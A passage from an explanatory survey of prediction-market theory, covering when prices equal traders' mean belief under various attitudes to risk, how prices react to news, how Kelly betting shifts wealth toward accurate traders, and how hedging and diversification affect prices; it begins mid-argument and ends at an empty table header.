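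If the mean belief is one half, the price is also one half. The proof pairs each trader above the mean with one equally far below it, as in the two-trader example, and compares how much the two would trade if the price equalled the mean. This argument does not work for γ above 0 and up to ½, so Gjerstad used numerical calculations for that range, which gave a price between the mean and one half.

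### When the price equals the mean belief

He and Treich show that when all traders have the same wealth and the same risk-averse utility function, log utility is the only utility function that makes the price equal the mean belief for every distribution of beliefs. To prove this, they consider traders who barely disagree. If a trader's demand curves upwards as belief rises, traders above the mean want to buy slightly more than those below it want to sell, so the price must exceed the mean. The price can equal the mean for every distribution only if demand rises in a straight line with belief, which happens only with log utility.

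He and Treich also asked which beliefs make the price equal the mean belief whatever utility function the traders share. Beliefs symmetric about one half do so, as long as only one price clears the market. Swapping the labels Yes and No would leave such a market unchanged, so both contracts must cost 50 cents. In their 2012 working paper, *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Prediction Market Accuracy*, they claimed that no other beliefs have this property, but they supported the claim with only one family of asymmetric beliefs. The published version omits the claim. It is true, at least if all beliefs stay some distance away from 0 and 1. If the price equals the mean for every γ, then every term in the expansion of total demand in powers of 1/γ must be zero, which requires the mean to be one half and the beliefs to be symmetric around it.

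The condition that only one price clears the market is needed because some utility functions allow several. He and Treich find that with quadratic utility, a market of two traders with beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9 can clear at about 24, 50 or 76 cents. There are several clearing prices because traders with quadratic utility become more averse to a given gamble as they get richer. This cannot happen with CRRA or CARA utility.

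For other cases, two properties of the utility function determine which way the price errs.

- **Absolute risk aversion**, A = −u″/u′, is the proportional rate at which the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth grows. It measures how much a person dislikes a small gamble.
- **Absolute prudence**, P = −u‴/u″, is the proportional rate at which that fall slows down. It measures how strongly risk changes a person's decisions, such as how much to save.

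He and Treich prove that, for all distributions of beliefs symmetric about their mean, the price lies between the mean and one half if prudence P is greater than twice risk aversion A, and farther from one half than the mean if P is less than 2A. The threshold is 2A because 1/u′ is linear in wealth w exactly when P = 2A. Log utility meets this condition, since its 1/u′ equals w, and the price then equals the mean.

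For CRRA utility, A = γ/w and P = (γ + 1)/w, so P exceeds 2A whenever γ is below 1. This proves the part of the result that Gjerstad had only checked numerically. For CARA utility, A and P both equal a, so P is always less than 2A and prices are too extreme.

If beliefs are right on average, a γ below 1 therefore produces the favourite–longshot bias. Economists had often attributed that bias to gamblers who enjoy risk, but Gjerstad pointed out that mildly risk-averse gamblers would produce it too. A γ above 1 produces the opposite bias. According to Gjerstad, typical estimates of γ range from 0.5 to 1.5, so even the direction of the error is unclear.

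The symmetry of traders' beliefs also matters. Suppose three quarters of traders believe 0.1 and the rest believe 0.9, so that the mean is 0.30. With γ = ½, the price is 27.2 cents, which is farther from one half than the mean, not nearer as one might expect. With γ = 2, the price is exactly 30 cents, even though the traders do not have log utility. (The price equals the mean belief for any two groups of traders with γ = 2 whose beliefs add up to 1, however large each group is.) An observer who knows γ but not how beliefs are distributed can't be sure which way to correct the price.

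### Traders who differ in caution

All the theorems above assume that every trader has the same utility function. He and Treich drop this assumption in an example with two CARA traders whose beliefs are 0.1 and 0.9. These beliefs are symmetric about their mean of 0.5, so the price would be 50 cents if both traders were equally risk-averse. If the trader who believes 0.9 is three times as risk-averse as the other, the price is 25 cents. If the trader who believes 0.1 is three times as risk-averse instead, the price is 75 cents.

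A CARA trader's demand is inversely proportional to their risk aversion, a, so a trader who is three times as risk-averse has a third of the influence on the price. Suppose the less risk-averse trader has log-odds of −2.2 and the other has log-odds of +2.2. Their average, weighted three to one, is −1.1, which corresponds to a price of 0.25. Higher risk aversion reduces a trader's influence in the same way as having less money under log utility or betting a smaller Kelly fraction.

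This distortion is much larger than the one a shared γ typically causes. It arises whenever people on one side of a question tend to be bolder than those on the other. Boldness is also harder to observe than wealth. A trade record shows who staked a lot, but a large stake could come from a bold trader who disagrees slightly with the price or a cautious one who disagrees strongly.

### More than two outcomes

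When an event has several possible outcomes, the price of one can depend on disagreements about the others. In an example from He and Treich, two CARA traders agree about one of three outcomes and disagree about the other two. Suppose they hold the following beliefs.

| Outcome | First trader | Second trader | Mean belief | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.472 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.264 |
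| C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.264 |

When traders have the same constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), prices are proportional to the geometric mean of their beliefs. Suppose two traders both give outcome A a 40% chance, but one gives B 10% and C 50%, while the other gives B 50% and C 10%. The geometric mean is 0.40 for A, but for B and C it is √(0.1 × 0.5), or about 0.224, which is below their ordinary mean of 0.30. The prices of the three contracts must add up to $1, so each geometric mean is divided by their total, 0.847. Contract A therefore costs 47.2 cents, even though both traders give it a 40% chance. In *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022) also obtain a geometric mean when CARA traders trade repeatedly with an automated market maker.

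If the exchange instead offered only contracts on A and its opposite, the two traders would agree completely and the price of A would be 40 cents. The price of A therefore depends on which other contracts the exchange lists, even if nobody's opinion of A changes. In a market with many candidates or inflation ranges, this problem affects every price that someone reads as a probability.

With log utility and equal wealth, each price equals the mean belief for any number of outcomes, as long as traders can bet on each outcome separately. This equality does not hold for a single contract that pays varying amounts. In their working paper, He and Treich describe a contract that pays $1, $2 or $3. One trader thinks the three payments are equally likely and expects $2. The other gives them probabilities of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 and expects $2.50. The mean of their expectations is $2.25, but with log utility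 the contract costs $2.227. The vote-share contracts in the 1988 Iowa market also paid varying amounts.

### How large the gap is

For risk-averse traders whose beliefs were spread over ten points, Wolfers and Zitzewitz typically found a gap of less than one point between the price and the mean belief. The gap grew when they doubled the spread, and it was largest for prices close to $0 or $1. They concluded that it is likely to be small for most practical purposes. In their working paper, He and Treich called the conditions under which the price equals the mean belief "very stringent" and wrote that one cannot realistically expect prices to reflect only the mean of participants' beliefs.

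The two pairs of economists are answering different questions, and their mathematics agrees. The approximation that He and Treich use in their proof also shows how large the gap is when traders differ only in their beliefs. If beliefs have mean μ and variance σ², then for modest disagreement

price − mean belief ≈ (1/γ − 1) × (½ − μ)σ²/(μ(1 − μ)).

The formula for CARA traders has zero in place of 1/γ. The gap depends on the variance of beliefs, so doubling their spread makes the gap about four times as large. In Manski's model, doubling a small spread only doubles the gap, but the gap is much larger to begin with. The table below compares prices for beliefs spread evenly over various intervals.

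| Beliefs range over | Mean belief | Risk-neutral, fixed budgets | γ = ½ | Log | CARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.773 | 0.798 | 0.800 | 0.802 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.750 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.807 |
| 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.714 | 0.776 | 0.800 | 0.843 |
| 0.00 to 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.037 |

In the top two rows, the risk-averse traders' prices are all within one point of the mean, as in the simulations. Gjerstad found similarly small gaps between the price and the mean when traders disagreed much more widely but their beliefs clustered around the mean. The price was always within 0.8 cents of the mean for bell-shaped distributions of beliefs spanning 60 to 100 points, with means between 0.3 and 0.7 and γ between 0.68 and 0.97. However, that range of γ is close to 1, which tends to make the gap small.

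In the bottom row, all the risk-averse prices are again within about a point of the mean, but 3.7 cents is about a quarter below the mean of 5 cents, and 5.7 cents is 14% above it. A one-point error may be serious for anyone using a market to estimate the chance of a rare event, because they need the relative error to be small.

Lopsided beliefs also widen the gap between the price and the mean belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz extended Manski's bounds to risk-averse traders by finding the highest and lowest mean beliefs compatible with a given price. At a price of 75 cents, Manski's bounds are 0.56 and 0.94. Applying their method gives a range of 0.70 to 0.83 for γ = ½ and 0.625 to 0.81 for γ = 2. Risk aversion narrows the range, but it is still more than ten percentage points wide unless γ is close to 1.

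The gap should therefore be small when traders have similar wealth and caution and disagree moderately about an event that is neither very likely nor very unlikely. That probably describes many contracts. The simulations do not cover traders whose caution is related to their beliefs, the case in which He and Treich found a gap of 25 points. When wealth is related to beliefs, Wolfers and Zitzewitz show that the price equals the wealth-weighted mean of traders' beliefs. They suggest that this may be a better forecast than the unweighted mean if accurate traders tend to grow rich.

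The size of the gap also depends on whether traders are cautious with their total wealth or only with the money in their betting account. Log utility implies very large bets. At a price of 70 cents, a trader who believes the probability is 0.9 would stake two thirds of their wealth. If the earlier saver with $50,000 and a $100 deposit had log utility over the whole $50,000, they would want to stake the entire deposit as soon as their belief exceeded 0.7006, almost exactly as in Manski's model. The small gaps in the simulations therefore depend on traders either treating their betting account as their entire wealth or depositing enough that the limit rarely binds.

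*When do prediction markets return average beliefs?* (Mantovani and Filippin, 2026) tested in a laboratory whether risk aversion moves prices as the theory predicts. Mantovani and Filippin measured the risk aversion of 440 participants with a separate investment task and grouped them into 40 markets of 11 people. The average γ was 0.23 in the less risk-averse groups and 1.41 in the more risk-averse ones. Participants traded a contract on whether most of the marbles in an urn were blue, and each received a private clue about the number of blue marbles. The clues left some traders certain and others with no idea, so they disagreed widely. When the clues justified an average belief of 71%, the theory predicted a price of about 60 cents in the less risk-averse groups and 75 cents in the more risk-averse ones.

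The two kinds of market did not differ significantly. The experiment could reliably detect only large effects, but the predicted effect was large. More cautious participants traded less, as the theory predicts. But in the markets where everyone submitted orders in advance and all trades took place at one price, participants switched from buying to selling at a price closer to one half than their stated belief. In every demand function in this section, traders switch exactly at their belief. If real traders don't, prices can be biased towards one half for a reason unrelated to γ.

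## How prices respond to news and how winnings change traders' influence

In the models so far, traders bet once, and their beliefs and budgets never change. In real markets, news changes beliefs, and every settled contract moves money from some traders to others. Both changes affect the price.

### Why the price moves less than beliefs do

Bayes' rule is the correct way to update a probability after news. It multiplies the odds on an event by L, which is how many times likelier the news is if the event will happen than if it will not. If L is 4, someone who started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, should move to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%.

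In *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) asked whether the price follows the same rule when traders start with different opinions but all agree on L. Their first model has Manski's risk-neutral traders with limited budgets. In their example, people bet on whether Italy will beat Denmark at soccer, and news of an injury favours Italy. The Italy contract becomes more expensive, so Italy's supporters can afford fewer contracts, while Denmark's supporters can afford more of theirs. The two sides must hold equal numbers of contracts, so some people who would otherwise have backed Denmark have to back Italy. The price equals the belief of the trader on the borderline between the two sides. After the news, that trader is someone who started with a lower opinion of Italy's chances than the previous borderline trader did.

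Let G(x) be the share of the money held by traders whose belief before the news was x or less. A trader whose belief after the news equals the price π must have started at π/((1 − π)L + π). Everyone who started higher buys Yes, and the price equals the share of money on Yes, so

π = 1 − G(π/((1 − π)L + π)).

If the starting beliefs range evenly from 0 to 1, then G(x) = x and the equation simplifies to π/(1 − π) = √L. Without news, the price is 50 cents. When the news has L = 4, the odds are 2 to 1 and the price is 66.7 cents, compared with 80 cents under Bayes' rule.

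At 80 cents, only the traders who started above 0.5 would buy Yes. They have half the money, which is too little to clear the market at that price, as in the earlier example with 1,000 traders. At 66.7 cents, traders who started between 0.333 and 0.5 also buy Yes, and the two sides buy equal numbers of contracts.

The shortfall depends on how much traders disagree. If their starting beliefs range only from 0.4 to 0.6, the same news produces a price of 76.4 cents.

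This gives another explanation of the favourite–longshot bias. In the market with beliefs spread from 0 to 1, L is 81 when the price is 90 cents, so an observer who started at 50% would now put the probability at 98.8%. At 10 cents, the observer would put it at 1.2%. Ali's explanation assumes that traders' beliefs are right on average, which Ottaviani and Sørensen consider contentious. Their own explanation doesn't need that assumption, but the price at which contracts go from too expensive to too cheap depends on how often such events happen. If 90% of such events happen, every contract priced above 10 cents is too cheap.

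### Which attitudes to risk remove the effect

With CARA utility, the price responds to news exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The news adds ln L to every trader's log-odds. The price's log-odds are an average of the traders' log-odds, so they also rise by ln L.

Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that the price responds too little to news whenever traders disagree and their absolute risk aversion falls as they get richer, even if nothing limits their bets. Absolute risk aversion falls with wealth for all CRRA traders. When good news raises the price, the position an optimist wants costs more, which has the same effect as a loss of wealth and makes the optimist more cautious. Pessimists gain from the higher price and become bolder. The price would overreact if traders instead became somewhat more risk-averse as they grew richer.

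The table shows the price after favourable news when starting beliefs range evenly from 0 to 1 and the price without news is 50 cents.

| L | Risk-neutral, fixed budgets | Log | CARA (same as Bayes' rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.614 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.717 | 0.800 |
| 20 | 0.817 | 0.887 | 0.952 |
| 100 | 0.909 | 0.963 | 0.990 |

With log utility, the price equals the traders' mean belief both with and without the news, but it still moves too little, because the average of beliefs that each follow Bayes' rule does not itself follow the rule. For example, if L is 4, two traders who start at 0.9 and 0.1 move to 0.973 and 0.308, so their mean rises from 0.50 to only 0.64, whereas Bayes' rule would take a belief of 0.50 to 0.80. The error is small when traders roughly agree. With starting beliefs between 0.4 and 0.6 and the same L, the log-utility price is 79.7 cents, close to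 the 80 cents that Bayes' rule gives.

*Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2009) shows that the same result holds when each trader has a private piece of the evidence, provided that traders can infer all of it from the price. The price then reflects all the evidence but still differs from the probability that the evidence supports. Anyone who knew how the starting beliefs were distributed could calculate L from a price of 66.7 cents and correct the forecast to 80%.

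These results apply to events with two outcomes. With three or more, news about one outcome also changes the relative prices of the others, and that outcome's own price may overreact.

### Momentum and reversal

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the price responds weakly only to news that arrives before traders have taken their positions. Later news leads to no further trade, and the price follows Bayes' rule exactly, starting from the borderline trader's belief. The optimists already own their contracts, so a higher price no longer limits how many they can hold.

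The initial error still affects later price changes. Suppose the price is 66.7 cents after the first news, and an observer who started at 50% now believes 80%. The next news is a poll that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the event will happen. A favorable poll would raise the price to 88.9 cents, and an unfavorable one would lower it to 33.3 cents. The observer expects a favorable poll with probability 0.68, so the expected price after the poll is 71.1 cents. The observer therefore expects the first rise to be followed, on average, by another, a pattern called momentum. The borderline trader, who believes 66.7%, expects no change on average.

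After a good poll, the observer's belief is 94.1%, 5.2 points above the price. After a bad poll, it is 50%, 16.7 points above the price. The observer therefore expects the price to rise more by settlement after a bad poll than after a good one. The price change caused by the poll is thus negatively correlated with the change from then until settlement, a pattern Ottaviani and Sørensen call reversal. They prove both patterns for markets that treat Yes and No symmetrically.

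As evidence, they cite two studies of soccer betting. Gil and Levitt found that prices during the 2002 World Cup responded incompletely to goals and that successive price changes tended to go in the same direction. Croxson and Reade found that prices did not drift during half-time. The model fits both findings because its prices continue in the same direction only when more news arrives. If bettors were just slow to react, they would have kept moving the price during the break. But many people bet before kick-off, so the model can explain a weak response to a goal only if enough new betting takes place after the goal. The weak responses to scoring runs in Kalshi's sports markets raise the same difficulty.

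### How winnings change the weights

Over a series of markets, the price also changes because winners have more money to bet. A log-utility trader with wealth w buys w(q − π)/(π(1 − π)) contracts. If the event happens, each contract gains 1 − π, and the trader's wealth becomes

w + w(q − π)/π = w × q/π.

If the event does not happen, wealth becomes w × (1 − q)/(1 − π). Traders therefore gain or lose depending on how far their probability for the actual outcome was above or below its price.

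Suppose the earlier optimist, who puts the probability at 0.9, and the sceptic, who puts it at 0.5, each have $100, and the contract costs 70 cents. They will bet on a series of identical, independent events without changing their minds.

| First event | Optimist's wealth | Sceptic's wealth | Price for the next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happens | $128.57 | $71.43 | 0.757 |
| Does not happen | $33.33 | $166.67 | 0.567 |

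A statistician who gave equal probability to two hypotheses, "the chance is 0.9" and "the chance is 0.5", would reach the same numbers. After the event happened once, Bayes' rule would raise the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.643, which is also the optimist's new share of the money. The statistician's forecast for the next event would be 0.757. Prices can therefore adjust to past outcomes even when no trader changes their beliefs.

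Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated this process with 100 log-utility traders who had equal wealth and random fixed beliefs between 0 and 1. In one run, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and the traders with beliefs near two thirds became the richest. Wealth was spread across beliefs almost exactly as a Bayesian would spread probability after seeing the same rounds, having started out considering every probability equally likely. That Bayesian would give the event a probability of 11/17, or about 65%, in the next round.

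They also proved a guarantee about accuracy that holds for any series of events, related or not, and for traders who change their beliefs from one event to the next. It measures errors by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, added up over all events. If a trader starts with a share w of the money, then

market's log loss ≤ trader's log loss + ln(1/w).

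The proof starts from the trader's final share of the money, which is w times the product of the probabilities the trader gave to the actual outcomes, divided by the product of the market's prices for those outcomes. No share can exceed 1, so the market's product is at least w times the trader's. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

If 100 traders start with equal wealth and all bet the full Kelly amount, the market's total log loss is at most 4.6 more than the best trader's, however many events there are. Over 1,000 events, that is less than 0.005 per event. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. But it only guarantees that the market will do nearly as well as its best trader, who may not be very good.

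### Betting less than the Kelly amount

Wealth moves more slowly between traders who stake only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated their simulation with λ = 0.2 and a true chance of 50%. The observed frequency of the event settled down, but the price kept fluctuating. The price followed a weighted frequency in which each outcome lost 4% of its weight each round, a rate they chose by hand to fit the data. An outcome from 17 rounds earlier therefore counted half as much as the latest one. Wealth stayed more evenly spread than Bayes' rule would imply, so recent wins and losses continued to move the price. This sensitivity to recent outcomes is a disadvantage when the true chance is constant, but it could help if the chance changed over time.

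Since betting a smaller fraction amounts to giving the market price more weight, Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that traders adjust this weight according to their results. A trader who starts with equal weight on their own forecasts and the market price, and then updates the weights this way, can lose at most half of their wealth.

### When accurate traders end up with the money

Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that accurate traders tend to grow rich. According to a stronger version of this idea, the market selection hypothesis, the most accurate traders own everything and set the price in the long run.

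The usual measure of accuracy in this literature is relative entropy. If the true probability is p, the relative entropy of a belief q is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Relative entropy is the average extra log loss from believing q when the true probability is p. Among full Kelly traders with fixed beliefs who bet repeatedly on the same kind of event, the one with the lowest relative entropy eventually takes all the money. The price then equals that trader's belief, whether or not it is correct.

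Money can move slowly to the more accurate traders. Suppose the true probability is 0.6. One trader knows this but has 1% of the money, and everyone else believes 0.5. The trader's wealth relative to everyone else's grows by an average of 2% per event, so the trader would need about 228 events to hold half the money. A sports bettor might bet on that many events in a season, but that many presidential elections would take about 900 years.

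Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, examined a more general case in which people also decide how much to spend and save. They found that in complete markets, where people can buy a claim on any future sequence of outcomes, long-run survival depends only on beliefs and patience, not on attitudes to risk. Dindo and Massari (2020), in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, credit Alvaro Sandroni with the result that when traders in such markets are equally patient, anyone less accurate than another trader eventually loses everything.

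A trader with less accurate beliefs can end up with all the money if they are more patient. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give each trader a survival index, ln β − relative entropy, where β measures patience and relative entropy measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities. The wealth share of any trader without the highest index shrinks toward zero. With log utility, a trader spends a fraction 1 − β of their wealth each period. If an event has a 50% chance, a trader who believes 0.5 but spends 5% of their wealth per period has an index of −0.051. A trader who believes 0.6 and spends 2% has an index of −0.041, so the second trader ends up with all the money and the price settles at 60 cents.

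Blume and Easley also found that selection can fail in incomplete markets, where attitudes to risk can affect who survives. The theorem also doesn't cover people who choose each bet without planning for later ones.

### Bold bettors and luck

In *Betting, Selection, and Luck*, Bottazzi and Giachini (2019) studied pairs of traders who choose each bet separately. They found that luck can decide who ends up with everything, especially when traders are less risk-averse than log utility implies.

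Suppose the true probability is 0.5, one trader believes 0.3 and the other 0.7, and both have γ = ½. If the second trader has nearly all the money, the price is close to 70 cents. The first trader then bets so heavily against the event that a log-utility trader would make the same bet only with a belief of 0.07. A belief of 0.07 is much further from the true probability than 0.7 is, so the first trader tends to lose what little they have. If the first trader has nearly all the money instead, the second tends to lose theirs for the same reason. Early luck therefore decides which trader ends up with nearly all the money, and the price settles near either 30 or 70 cents.

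With γ = 2, both traders survive instead, and the price keeps moving between their beliefs. When the price is 70 cents, the poorer trader bets like a log-utility trader who believes the probability is 0.5, which is correct, and so recovers.

Manski's traders are an extreme case because, if they stake their entire wealth on each event, everyone on the losing side drops out after the first one.

### Cautious bettors and the average price

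When traders bet cautiously, those with inaccurate beliefs can keep some of their money, and this can bring the price closer to the true probability. In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues (2014) simulated two traders betting on an event with a true probability of 0.6. One trader believed the probability was 0.3 and the other believed it was 0.8. When both bet the full Kelly amount, the trader who believed 0.8 ended up with all the money and the price settled at 80 cents. When both bet 1% of the Kelly amount, the trader who believed 0.3 kept about 40% of the money on average, and the price averaged about 60 cents.

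The poorer trader can recover because a fractional Kelly bettor gives some weight to the price. With λ = 0.5 and a price near 80 cents, the poorer trader, who believes 0.3, bets like a full Kelly trader who believes 0.55. That is closer to the true probability of 0.6 than the rich trader's 0.8, so money flows back to the poorer trader. In this example, both traders survive if they bet less than about 85% of the Kelly amount. If both beliefs had been too high or both too low, the more accurate trader would have ended up with all the money, whatever fraction they bet.

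Kets and colleagues concluded that the long-run price reflects the true probability when bets are small. *Far from the Madding Crowd* (Bottazzi and Giachini, 2016) ran the 1% simulation a million times for each of several true probabilities and found that the average price was slightly but measurably wrong for many of them. The error disappears only as bets shrink towards zero. With larger bets, the average price can be further from the true probability than one of the traders' beliefs. In the paper's example, the true probability is 0.2, and two traders who believe it is 0.1 and 0.32 each bet 96% of the Kelly amount. The average price is 0.319, nearly 12 points too high, while the first trader's belief is only 10 points too low.

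That comparison uses distance in percentage points. Bottazzi and Giachini also prove that the average price is more accurate than either trader's belief, measured by relative entropy, whenever both traders survive. But an average over many rounds is of limited use to someone who needs a forecast today, because the price on any particular day may be close to either belief.

They also object that betting 1% of the Kelly amount corresponds to a γ between 75 and 120, far above what experiments find in people. This objection is weaker if traders bet little because they trust the price. Dindo and Massari analyse such traders, who combine a fixed opinion of their own with the market consensus. If at least two of them have opposite biases and give the consensus enough weight, the consensus is more accurate than the best individual opinion, and it approaches the true probability as that weight approaches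 100%.

However, the traders must keep some weight on their own opinions. Bottazzi and Giachini consider a trader who adopts the last price as their belief. In every case they computed, a trader too small to affect the price made money this way. But if one of the two main traders does this, the price drifts all the way to the other's belief, even if the trader who copies the price originally knew the true probability.

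### New traders and departures

All these long-run results assume that the same people keep betting and reinvest their winnings. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) presents a model in which people die and new ones arrive, and finds that selection then fails because those with accurate beliefs die before they have had time to profit from them. The price depends on "rich people who were right in the past". Prediction market traders can leave much sooner, by withdrawing their winnings or losing interest, and newcomers bring money they earned elsewhere. A trader's current wealth is therefore only weak evidence of forecasting skill, particularly on questions that rarely recur.

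## Hedging, diversification and risks outside the market

In the models so far, the event affects a trader's wealth only through their bets on it. In practice, an election may also change someone's taxes, and a recession may cost them their job. People with such stakes can have a reason to trade even when they agree on the probability, and the price can differ from the probability they agree on. (The no-trade theorem excludes this case.)

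### What a dollar is worth in each outcome

Suppose a trader gives the event a probability p and will have wealth W₁ if it happens and W₀ if it does not, counting everything they own. Buying slightly more of the contract adds 1 − π to wealth if the event happens and removes π if it does not. The trader stops adjusting their position when the expected gain in utility equals the expected loss:

p(1 − π)u′(W₁) = (1 − p)π u′(W₀).

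Here u′ is marginal utility, the value of one more dollar. Rearranging gives

π/(1 − π) = p/(1 − p) × u′(W₁)/u′(W₀).

The odds implied by the price π are the odds of the event multiplied by the ratio of a dollar's value if the event happens to its value if it doesn't. Economists call π a state price, the price of $1 paid in one outcome only. A dollar is worth more to risk-averse people when they are poorer, so a contract that pays in bad times is priced above the probability of the event, and one that pays in good times is priced below it. For risk-neutral traders the ratio is 1, so the price equals the probability.

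He and Treich work this out for log-utility traders who all have wealth w and all gain Δ if the event happens. Each trader's demand is

x = [w(p − π) − Δπ(1 − p)]/(π(1 − π)).

If everyone also has the same belief, nobody can find a partner to trade with, so the price must make x zero:

π = wp/(w + Δ(1 − p)).

Suppose each trader has $100, believes the event has a 50% chance of happening, and gains $20 outside the market if it does. The price is then 50/110, or 45.5 cents. At 50 cents, each trader would want to insure themselves by selling 20 contracts, which would leave them with $110 whether or not the event happened. With no one willing to buy, the price falls until traders no longer want to sell. If each trader instead loses $20 when the event happens, the price is 55.6 cents.

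The table shows the price of a contract on an event that everyone considers 10% likely, when the event changes everyone's wealth by the same percentage.

| Change in wealth if the event happens | Log (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% gain | 0.085 | 0.072 | 0.043 |
| None | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5% loss | 0.105 | 0.110 | 0.126 |
| 20% loss | 0.122 | 0.148 | 0.253 |
| 50% loss | 0.182 | 0.308 | 0.780 |

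Caring about the outcome affects the price only if the outcome changes how useful an extra dollar is to the trader. A forum post, *Risk Premiums vs Prediction Markets*, gives the example of an England football fan with $10 and log utility, who values a win at $10 and a defeat at minus $8. The fan thinks a win is 50% likely but would pay up to 91 cents for a contract that pays $1 if England lose. The formula gives this price because the example treats happiness as money, so the fan has the equivalent of $20 after a win and $2 after a defeat. But if a defeat makes the fan sad without making an extra dollar more useful, the ratio of marginal utilities is 1 and the fan has no reason to hedge.

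### Stakes that cancel and stakes that do not

Now suppose that half the traders gain $20 if the event happens and the other half lose $20. All have $100 and believe the probability is 0.5. At 50 cents, each gainer sells 20 contracts to a loser. The gainers then have $110 and the losers $90, whatever happens. All the trading is hedging, yet the price equals the probability. When traders agree on the probability, the same result holds for any risk-averse utility function, because each side can remove all its risk.

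He and Treich note that with log utility, the price still equals the mean belief when traders' beliefs differ, as long as their outside stakes in the event average zero and are uncorrelated with their beliefs. A modest correlation moves the price only slightly. For example, if traders who would gain from the event put its probability at 0.6 and those who would lose put it at 0.4, the price is 51 cents instead of 50.

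People with no stake in an event can also take on some of other people's risk. Suppose 100 farmers with $100 each will lose $20 if the summer is dry, which everyone considers 50% likely. If only farmers trade, a contract that pays $1 in a dry summer costs 55.6 cents. If 900 equally wealthy outsiders join them, the average loss per trader falls to $2 and the price falls to 50.5 cents. Each outsider sells about two contracts and so takes on little risk. If a dry summer raised everyone's food bills, the outsiders would have a similar stake and the price would stay higher.

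*Risk Premiums vs Prediction Markets* makes the same distinction between car insurance and shares. Insurers hold large reserves and do not care whether a particular driver crashes, so competition pushes premiums towards the expected cost. But in a recession nearly everyone becomes poorer at once, and few people would rather have extra money in good times than in bad. Shares must therefore offer an extra average return, called a risk premium, to attract buyers. More traders cannot compete this premium away if they all bear the same risk.

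The post suggests a rough ceiling on the premium by assuming that no relevant investment's expected yearly return exceeds the safe rate by more than half the return's standard deviation. For a one-year contract, this limits the gap between price and probability to 0.5√(p(1 − p)), which is 25 points at a probability of 50% and 11 points at 5%. One commenter objected that Bitcoin had recently done far better, and the post's author replied that the best performers in hindsight are weak evidence of what investors could have expected. The ceiling is loose in any case, because a contract would reach it only if the event were the sole cause of changes in the value of a dollar.

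Traders can diversify away the risk of most sports results, but not that of recessions, inflation and some elections. For many events, no combination of other assets reproduces the contract's payoff, so arbitrage only limits the price to a range, and the actual price depends on who is trading. The survey *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (2026) includes prediction market events among the risks that can often be only partly hedged, and describes a unique set of risk-adjusted probabilities for them as unrealistic.

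### Betting on many contracts at once

When a trader spreads money over many independent contracts, no single result changes their wealth much, so they judge each contract almost as a risk-neutral person would. This should bring prices closer to beliefs. But the trader's money is limited, and if it all goes to the largest mispricings, the small ones will remain. Research on simultaneous Kelly bets supports this argument in practice, though not quite in theory.

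Medo, Pis'mak and Zhang (2008), in *Diversification and limited information in the Kelly game*, studied a gambler who can play M independent games at once, each paying even money with a winning probability p. When the total stake is small, the best fraction of wealth to bet on each game is approximately

f = (2p − 1)/(M(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)).

If the edge is small enough, this is close to 2p − 1, the stake for a single game, so the gambler bets on each game almost as if it were the only one.

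A Kelly bettor would stake 10% of their wealth on a contract that costs 50 cents and has a 55% chance of paying out. With ten such independent contracts available, the exact optimum is about 9% on each, or 90% in total, so the stake per contract hardly shrinks until the money runs out. With 100, the optimum is almost exactly 1% on each, which leaves virtually no cash. *Gambling the World Away* (Meister, 2023) likewise finds that a Kelly bettor's whole capital is in use once the number of bets is very large. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (Tepelyan and Lam, 2026) simulated up to 200 independent contracts with prices between 10 and 90 cents and also found that the best portfolios for large numbers of contracts were almost fully invested.

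Small mispricings still attract some money in theory. Long (2026), in *Utility-Invariant Support Selection and Eventwise Decoupling for Simultaneous Independent Multi-Outcome Bets*, proves that if a risk-averse trader keeps some cash, neither the other independent bets on offer nor the degree of risk aversion affects which outcomes the trader bets on. For a contract with two outcomes, such a trader buys at least a little of any outcome they believe is more likely than its price implies. Log-utility traders with independent bets of this kind always keep some cash, because all their bets could lose at once.

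The amount can be tiny, though. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and has a 51% chance of paying out. A Kelly bettor would stake 2% of their wealth on it if it were the only bet available, and about 1.75% if ten of the 55% contracts were also available. With 100 of those contracts available, even the richest person in the world would stake far less than a trillionth of a cent on it. Long also points out that the theorem fails once the trader's cash reaches zero, and that limits on total bets generally make it fail too, so the stake can be exactly zero in these cases.

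Tepelyan and Lam bound the growth rate with an argument that also shows how high a contract's expected return must be to attract money. If one contract is replaced by a safe bond with the same expected return, the trader has no reason to buy any contract with a lower expected return, since the bond is safer and returns more. A large portfolio of independent good bets is nearly as safe as a bond, so if it returns 10% on average, a contract must offer more than about 10% to attract a noticeable amount of money.

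If diversified traders all believe the event has probability q, they expect a return of q/π − 1 on a Yes contract priced at π and (1 − q)/(1 − π) − 1 on a No contract priced at 1 − π. If they require a return of 10%, they buy neither contract, and so don't move the price, when π is between q/1.1 and (q + 0.1)/1.1.

| Belief | Lowest price they ignore | Highest price they ignore |
|---|---|---|
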